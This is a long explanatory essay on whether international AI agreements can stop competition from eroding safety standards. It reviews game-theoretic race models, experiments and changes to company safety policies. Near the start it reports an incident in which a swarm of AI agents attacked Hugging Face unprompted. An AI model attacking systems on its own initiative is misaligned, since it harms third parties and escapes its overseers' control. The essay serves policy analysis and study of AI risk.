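# Whether a global framework for safe AI can stop competition from lowering safety standards

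## The question and the argument from nuclear power

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a requirement that an AI system must meet before its developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Governments set some of these standards by law, and companies set others for themselves. The companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability so far, compete for business. The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, compete for advantage. Many scientists, diplomats and heads of AI companies think this competition lowers safety standards. Some of them conclude, as an earlier generation did about nuclear energy, that the technology needs international rules. They often call such rules a framework, which can mean any international arrangement on AI, from a shared statement to a treaty with inspections.

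### The argument in steps

The reasoning has five steps:

1. Advanced AI can harm people far from the company or country that built it.
2. Making it safer costs time, money or performance.
3. A competitor that pays this cost alone falls behind those that do not.
4. Each competitor therefore pays less for safety than all of them would wish.
5. So they need a common rule, which lets each pay the cost without losing ground.

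Many governments agree that AI can do harm across borders. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at an AI summit in November 2023, they wrote that "many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature". Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), quotes the line in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). An attack in the summer of 2026 gave the claim some support. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could seize computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.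 Harm on that scale is still a forecast, and Amodei heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The second step concerns the safety cost, which is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to meet a safety standard. Extra months of testing are a safety cost, and so is refusing to sell a capability that customers want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is its chief executive and is describing his own company. Some safety work presumably pays for itself, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product, but the argument requires only that some of it does not.

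Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says companies will hesitate to limit their models' performance for fear of falling behind, and offers Boeing as a precedent. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. Boeing had a regulator at the time, so the case is also evidence that having a rule is not enough. How much ground a careful company loses must depend on how close its rivals are. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on extra tests and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead probably cannot.

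Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article, describes AI companies as hostages of one another because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. The harshest version of this in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cut it.

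A nuclear reactor accident can spread fallout over neighboring countries, and a seller of nuclear equipment that demands fewer guarantees can take customers from one that demands more. States responded with an international agency, inspections and shared export rules. People who compare AI with nuclear power cite this history to show that a dangerous technology needs common rules and that bitter rivals can agree on them. But the same methods might not work on AI. The Live Science article cautions that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The comparison can also support arrangements other than a treaty. The article proposes that AI companies police one another, as American reactor operators began to do after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

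### Leveling-down and its opposite

Leveling-down, more commonly called a race to the bottom, is a fall in safety standards that happens because each competitor fears losing to one that does less. A fall in standards alone doesn't show that competition caused it. A company may drop a test because a rival skipped it, or because the test turned out to measure nothing useful. Competitors can also spend too little on safety without any leveling-down. If the dangers grew faster than the standards, standards could rise every year and still be lower than what all the competitors would choose together.

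The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from American company law. A company in the United States can choose which state charters it, and that state collects fees in return. New Jersey enacted a liberal charter law with low fees around 1890, and Delaware tried to copy it. When Governor Woodrow Wilson later tightened New Jersey's law, Delaware took over much of the business. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Liggett Co. v. Lee*, described the contest among the states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The law professor William Cary made "race to the bottom" the usual name for it in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article on Delaware. Cary argued that Delaware's dependence on charter revenue had led it to write its law in favor of managers, often at the expense of shareholders. He proposed that Congress adopt federal standards of corporate responsibility,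 which would have set a minimum for every state.

Cary could appeal to Congress, but no comparable body has authority over the United States and China, so people who apply his phrase to AI end up discussing treaties. Scholars also still disagree about whether Cary was right about the states. Ralph Winter and Richard Posner replied in the 1970s that the states were racing to the top, because investors pay less for shares in a company under bad law, which gives managers a reason to pick a state with good law. Other scholars doubt that states compete much for charters.

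Research on other kinds of regulation is also mixed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls the race to the bottom a myth, partly because governments answer to voters as well as investors, and partly because regulation seldom costs producers enough to make them move. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati, who studied labor rights, found that countries competed less visibly, by leaving their labor laws in place but enforcing them less. If AI companies behave the same way, they may shorten their safety tests without changing their written safety policies.

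Strict rules can spread as well. When a large market requires a high standard, foreign producers must meet it to sell there, and they may find it cheaper to make one strict version of a product than two versions. They may then want the same rule at home, so that their local rivals must pay for the change too. Political scientists call this the California effect, after that state's limits on car exhaust, or the Brussels effect, after the European Union, whose rules the rest of the world often ends up following. This effect might make a treaty unnecessary if it worked fully for AI, but a government has most power over products sold in its own market, and much less over a model that a foreign developer trains and uses only in-house.

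### Companies against companies, states against states

Companies compete for customers, investors and skilled staff. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the present race among a few unencumbered companies for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, claims a potential market of $30 trillion.

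Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks companies can reverse part of it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He cites no outside evidence, but the mechanism is believable because talent is scarce and recruits can choose where to work. He adds that it works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

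States compete for power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that China's latest five-year plan urges the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. States also compete for investment, which is a closer parallel with Delaware, because a government can offer developers lighter rules in the hope that they will build on its territory.

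Competition between companies and competition between states call for different remedies. A government can pass a law that stops all of its own companies from lowering safety standards to compete. Its laws don't bind foreign governments, and fear of a foreign rival makes it slower to regulate its own companies. Amodei builds his plan around this difference. First, each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They will need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

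### What a framework may be

The least demanding kind of framework is a shared statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration. Such a statement records consensus on what is dangerous or desirable but creates no enforceable duties. China's account of the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping contains another example, the affirmation that AI must stay under human control.

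Governments can also exchange information. According to the American account of the same meeting, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open an incident channel, a fixed line of communication for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. War on the Rocks classes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals know more about each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. They would not restrain either country's AI development, and they include no means of enforcement.

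A common minimum standard goes further. All parties promise not to go below a set level of safety, though each may exceed it. Greminger supports one such proposal, the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which the Strategic Foresight Group set out in its report *The Essential Convergence*. Under the compact, states would align on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Corporate taxation shows how such a standard can weaken. In July 2021, 130 countries backed a minimum tax rate to stop governments from undercutting one another, but the United States withdrew in January 2025.

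The most demanding kind of framework is a verified limit on development itself, such as a cap on how fast developers may increase their models' capabilities. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its promise.

These differences matter because a shared statement or an incident channel does not change the third step of the argument. A developer that spends money on safety when its rivals do not still falls behind, whatever declarations its government has signed. A common minimum standard changes that if the other developers keep to it, and governments find out whether they do through verification. Rival powers could therefore sincerely announce a framework on AI while leveling-down continued.

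### The objection that rules would hand the lead to a rival

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the argument to states. It argues that a country racing to build AGI first may lose the race, provoke a war, or produce systems that nobody can control, and that the race itself may weaken both safety practices and the rules about them. The paper departs from the five steps by arguing that the United States should improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. It adds that China does not yet appear set on racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If the paper is right about China, the United States would lose less by being careful alone than the argument assumes.

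Trump takes the opposite view. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he told reporters in July 2026. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he rejected Amodei's call to slow down and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Yet he accepts much of the argument, since he too expects the side that holds back to lose. His objection is a serious one to restraint by the United States alone, but it has much less force against a rule that binds both countries and that both can check, because such a rule need not change the distance between them. That answer depends on whether they can check it. Amodei himself does not want to rely on trust. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that no slowdown may let China overtake, and he backs restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

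But a rule that preserves the gap between two rivals favors the one in front. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Karpf raises a similar suspicion about the companies, since he thinks Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but the competitor that is behind will want something in return for staying there, and the five steps don't specify what that might be.

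Three empirical questions remain. Is competition lowering AI safety standards? Have agreements stopped standards from falling in other fields, such as nuclear exports, reactors, banking and shipping, where rivals had similar reasons to undercut one another? And could the rivals in AI, above all the United States and China, reach such an agreement?

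## Why rivals cut safety, and when an agreement changes their choice

What competitors stand to win and lose determines whether a careful one loses ground and whether a common rule would help. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show which gains and losses lead competitors to lower their safety standards. It cannot measure the actual gains and losses, so most of the numbers in its models are assumptions.

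### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work starts from this model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.9, the chance of disaster is one in ten. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability, because only the winner's AI comes into use.

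In the model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival on a scale from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity can raise the danger, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety, but then it faces a larger risk of disaster. It stops wanting to overtake when its own reckless victory would be worth no more to it than the leader's victory, which happens when s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. At that point the two scores are equal, so Δ = s₁ − s₂ = e·s₁. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

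s₁ = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's technology stays the same, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Extra teams can also add to the danger, especially if taking risks does more than skill to decide who wins. With more teams, the gap between the best two tends to shrink, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models how safe and unsafe strategies spread among developers, gives a second reason. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who always cuts safety, and that developer then wins.

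The danger rises when teams learn about their own capabilities or about one another's, a result that surprised the researchers who found it. Presumably this is because a team can tell whether cutting safety would change the result only if it knows how close the race is. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that teams who hear of this finding might become secretive and so find it harder to trust each other. The finding also depends on each team choosing only once, and secrecy can do harm when rivals can watch each other and respond.

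### A worked example

A smaller race, with invented numbers, shows when an agreement can help. Two rivals each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets L, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 30% if the winner was fast.

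When L = 0, a party that is fast while its rival is careful wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 70% of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. If both parties are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. The table lists one party's expected payoff in every case.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | L = 0 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 66.5 |
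| Fast | Careful | 56 | 63.6 |
| Careful | Fast | 19 | 41.4 |
| Fast | Fast | 35 | 49 |

When L = 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A party gets more by going fast whether its rival is careful (56 instead of 47.5) or fast (35 instead of 19). Both parties therefore go fast and get 35 each, with a 30% chance of disaster. If both were careful, each would get 47.5 and the chance of disaster would be 5%.

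With L = 40, each side does best by matching its rival. Care beats speed by 66.5 to 63.6 against a careful rival, and speed beats care by 49 to 41.4 against a fast one. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. The same technology can produce both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, treats building nuclear weapons as something like a prisoner's dilemma, and using them, under mutual deterrence, as a stag hunt.

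The loser's payoff, L, matters so much because a party that would still do acceptably after losing has less reason to take risks to win, and it has something of its own to lose in a disaster. The game changes type when L reaches about 30. Above about 76, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no agreement is necessary. On the enmity scale used by Armstrong and colleagues, L = 0 is full enmity and L = 40 is 0.6.

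### When trust is enough and when it takes a penalty

At L = 40, a party that chooses care over speed gains 2.9 if its rival is careful and loses 7.6 if its rival is fast. Care is therefore the better choice if the party thinks its rival is more than about 72% likely to be careful. Consensus can work here because a joint statement or an exchange of information needs only to make each side that confident, and once both are careful, neither gains by switching to speed. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states more generally that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

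At L = 0, a party that is certain its rival will take care still gains 8.5 by going fast, so even a sincere joint statement wouldn't remove either party's incentive to cheat. Both will take care only if the expected penalty for cheating, which is the chance of detection times the penalty, exceeds 8.5. The penalty must therefore exceed 17 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and 85, which is most of the prize, if they catch one case in ten.

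Even an expected penalty above 8.5 may not be enough to slow two parties that are both already going fast. Against a fast rival, speed yields 16 more than care, so an expected penalty between 8.5 and 16 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At a penalty of 10, for example, each side must be about 80% confident that the other will be careful before care becomes its better choice. A treaty with weak inspections would therefore also need a good deal of trust, though inspections and trust can partly substitute for each other.

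With the same numbers, one party can do little alone to prevent disaster. If just one of the two is careful, the chance of disaster falls only from 30% to 25%, because the fast party usually wins. The careful party gives up 16, nearly half of its expected payoff, to achieve this reduction.

### Rivals who can watch each other

Real developers choose more than once, and can speed up or slow down in response to competitors. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took up Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development and asked when two firms that care only about profit would do so without a government forcing them.

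In their model, each firm can change its development speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than a firm's full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until it rises to their level.

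Firms pace when they race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. Racing together brings faster growth in profits but exposes both to disaster. Starting from the threshold, pacing is better for both if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the danger of racing, averaged into a constant rate, and g is the speed at which safety advances, on a scale where full speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that two evenly matched firms get from racing. If racing adds ten percentage points a year to profit growth, both firms do better by pacing once the danger of racing exceeds about 10% a year.

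A firm might still break away from an arrangement that is better for both firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms race when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do, as in an assurance game. Faster progress in safety and more patience favor pacing, but racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability. The model assumes that firms ignore harm to anyone else. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they took that harm into account.

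Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them. A longer delay before deployment lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, a team uses information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Companies can keep an AI system in-house for months, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems more realistic on this point. It also gives an economic reason for the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company.

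Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the causes of the race's speed. One is the contest for the commercial prize, which a lab has a better chance of winning if it arrives earlier. Another is what Gan calls the hazard externality, where each lab's speed adds danger for all the labs but each counts only its own share of that danger. Labs also prefer earlier profits to later ones.

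Gan's scenario has three labs and begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. If the labs race, they reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field after 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may put into capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The contest between the labs is the larger of two causes of the added risk. Removing it first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Because the two causes multiply each other, this share depends on which is removed first, and it averages 65% over both orders. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

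These numbers are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The size of the contest also depends partly on the method. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, calculates that impatience and the externality can explain little of that share, and attributes the rest to the contest. If the labs race for some other reason, such as a belief that they should be the ones to build this technology, its effect would be counted as part of the contest too.

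Two of Gan's results bear on what a safety standard should contain. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could race as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the reduction that a common rule would bring. This agrees with the worked example, where one party's care achieved very little.

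### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction, a worse disaster than one that leaves both sides with nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the prospect of a worse disaster can make rivals more careful, to the point where self-interest leads states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

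The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which can each race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about who would win, and the harm from losing control of the AI, which may be larger than the value of victory. Four situations can arise. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the states may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

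Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving toward the cases in which pausing is rational, because more people have come to see AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which reveal little about how the leaders of the United States and China weigh the danger. Only those leaders' beliefs matter in the model. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, disagrees with them about close races, arguing that evenly matched countries have more reason to avoid a race because neither can be confident of winning.

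*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first issued in 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about catastrophe. Tan considers two rivals already racing for AGI, each deciding when to deploy. The first to deploy safely wins nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would ruin both no matter who caused it. Because the loss from a catastrophe lowers the payoffs for deploying and waiting equally, it cancels out when a rival compares them. Rivals therefore deploy as though the danger weren't there, even when they expect to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy despite an expected loss. Tan expects that smaller disasters wouldn't deter them either, because the prize would remain intact.

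The worked example shows where the two papers differ. If L stays at 0 but each side loses 100 in a disaster instead of ending up with nothing, two careful parties get 42.5 each and a party that goes fast alone gets 31, so mutual care becomes stable. The worse disaster has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, much as Roussel and colleagues would predict. But against a rival that is going fast, care still lowers the chance of disaster only from 30% to 25%, so it is the better choice only if the loss exceeds 320. If care did not affect the chance of disaster, as Tan assumes, no loss would be large enough to make care the better choice.

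The disagreement is mostly about timing and how much one side's restraint can still accomplish. Tan draws this contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American research institute RAND. As Tan reports it, that study finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Its rivals can still choose whether to race, while Tan's rivals each take the other's race as given. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, begins with a model in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes matters worse, and only adding accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. If Tan is right, fear of misaligned AGI will not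 stop a race that is under way, and the remedies have to change the payoffs. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains.

### People and language models in the race

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played one of two companies in a race. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from then on it had a one in five chance of ending.

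Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in every round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

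The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60%, and a separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

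Players who lagged also chose Unsafe more often, which the authors attribute to a fear of falling behind. The statistical support for this pattern is modest. Among players who had chosen Safe against a Safe rival in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

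The design also limits what we can conclude about AI from the experiment. Every player had a rival, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disasters in the models. With the maximum risk at 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more than two who always chose Safe, about 61 against 59 in a race of average length. Cutting safety therefore did not harm them collectively at that risk level. It did at 60% and 90%, where many players still cut safety.

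*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reran the race with seven language models, using the same payoffs and risks, and added races with three to five players. The team, which included both of the original researchers, tested whether the language models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some could recite the rules well but kept poor track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, and rewording the game without changing its meaning could change their choices. The seven had no common strategy, and two with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to falling behind. The rerun therefore doesn't confirm the finding about laggards, and it is a reason to be wary of studies that use language models in place of people.

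### How much speed a safety cut buys

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down, and their results depend on how much. In the worked example with L = 0, suppose a fast party beats a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%. If the rival is careful, a party now gets 42 by going fast and 47.5 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, it gets 35 by going fast and 38 by being careful. Being careful is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so no treaty is needed to remove the dilemma.

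The advantage surely varies with the safety measure. Skipping a week of tests saves a week. Gan's calculation suggests that large cuts in research may delay a lab less than one would think, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A lab that halves the share it devotes to research finishes the 18-month period only about four months later, though that is a long time for companies that are nearly level. If customers reward safety, the advantage of cutting it shrinks.

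### One prize or several

Tan's result depends on second place being worth almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues vary the level of enmity but still assume a single winner. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, since both firms earn profits throughout, but the firms may still race. Leveling-down can therefore happen without a winner-takes-all contest, though such a contest makes restraint harder.

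No one knows whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage over the others. Rendall and colleagues call this a key issue and add that the mere worry that a rival might gain such an advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A government that overestimates the prize will behave as if L were 0, whatever its actual value.

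Rivals can also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms that share the winner's gains. In the worked example, if the winner had to give the loser 23 of its 100, neither side would gain by being the only one to go fast. Mutual care would then be stable without safety inspections, provided the loser could count on being paid. But someone would have to enforce the payment after one side had built the most powerful technology in the world, which may be harder than inspecting a laboratory beforehand.

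### Two powers, many players

Models of the race between the United States and China usually treat each country as a single actor with one set of payoffs. But Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, points out that a handful of companies are racing as well.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states competing to build AGI. In the first stage, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, the states repeatedly choose to comply with an arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying, so restraint can fail even when both governments want it. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects to be caught. The threat of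 punishment also weakens as AGI seems nearer, because little time remains to punish anyone. An agreement would be easiest to enforce while AGI still looks distant, when governments probably feel the least urgency about making one.

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that limits on development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument depends on this second claim because, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, restraint is not rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint is better for both sides in either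 game, but only in the assurance game does each side want to keep to it without the threat of a penalty.

The two countries are also unequally placed, unlike the parties in the worked example. An article from NIPP, an American defense think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and gains most by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat changes the payoffs in the same way as a penalty for cheating, but the penalty would be for refusing to sign.

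## How AI companies' safety policies have changed under competition

If the models are right, a company with close rivals will make weaker safety promises, or keep them less strictly, than one that is well ahead. Leading AI companies have published safety policies since 2023 and have revised them several times, often giving written reasons, so the prediction can be compared with what they wrote and did.

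### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to have stricter protective measures in place if a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Each set of measures had a number, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's AI outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

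OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, and Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its attempt to start a race to the top. Governments were also asking companies about safety around the time of the Bletchley summit, so imitation was probably not the only cause.

In May 2024, at a second AI summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Each also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or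 system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The promise in the Seoul commitments did not depend on what a company's rivals did. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company that ignored them. The commitments did not create a common minimum standard, because two companies could both keep the promise at very different levels of safety.

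### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protective measures, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own measures more protective than the other developer's.

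Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without saying so publicly, and require it to keep them stronger than those of the careless rival. If every company adopted the same clause, though, the least careful one would still set the level for the rest, because they would only need to stay slightly above it. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet, because a dangerous system adds less risk when another is already available.

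OpenAI added its new clause shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's safety practice weakened before its written policy did, much as some countries kept their labor laws but enforced them less.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its protective measures at least as strong as those it already has. It now only recommends some harder measures, such as security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

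Anthropic then lists what it will do in certain competitive situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it must.
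- If a competitor adopts a better protective measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the models predict that companies will lower their safety standards. Anthropic has since partly addressed this gap. By July 2026, it had stated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described the April revision that first raised the possibility as mostly a clarification.

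OpenAI starts from a strict requirement and may relax it if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from a looser one and will tighten it if its rivals are careful. Both behave like players in an assurance game. Anthropic also wants strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, which it could hardly get without some way for outsiders to see what happens inside rival laboratories.

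### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

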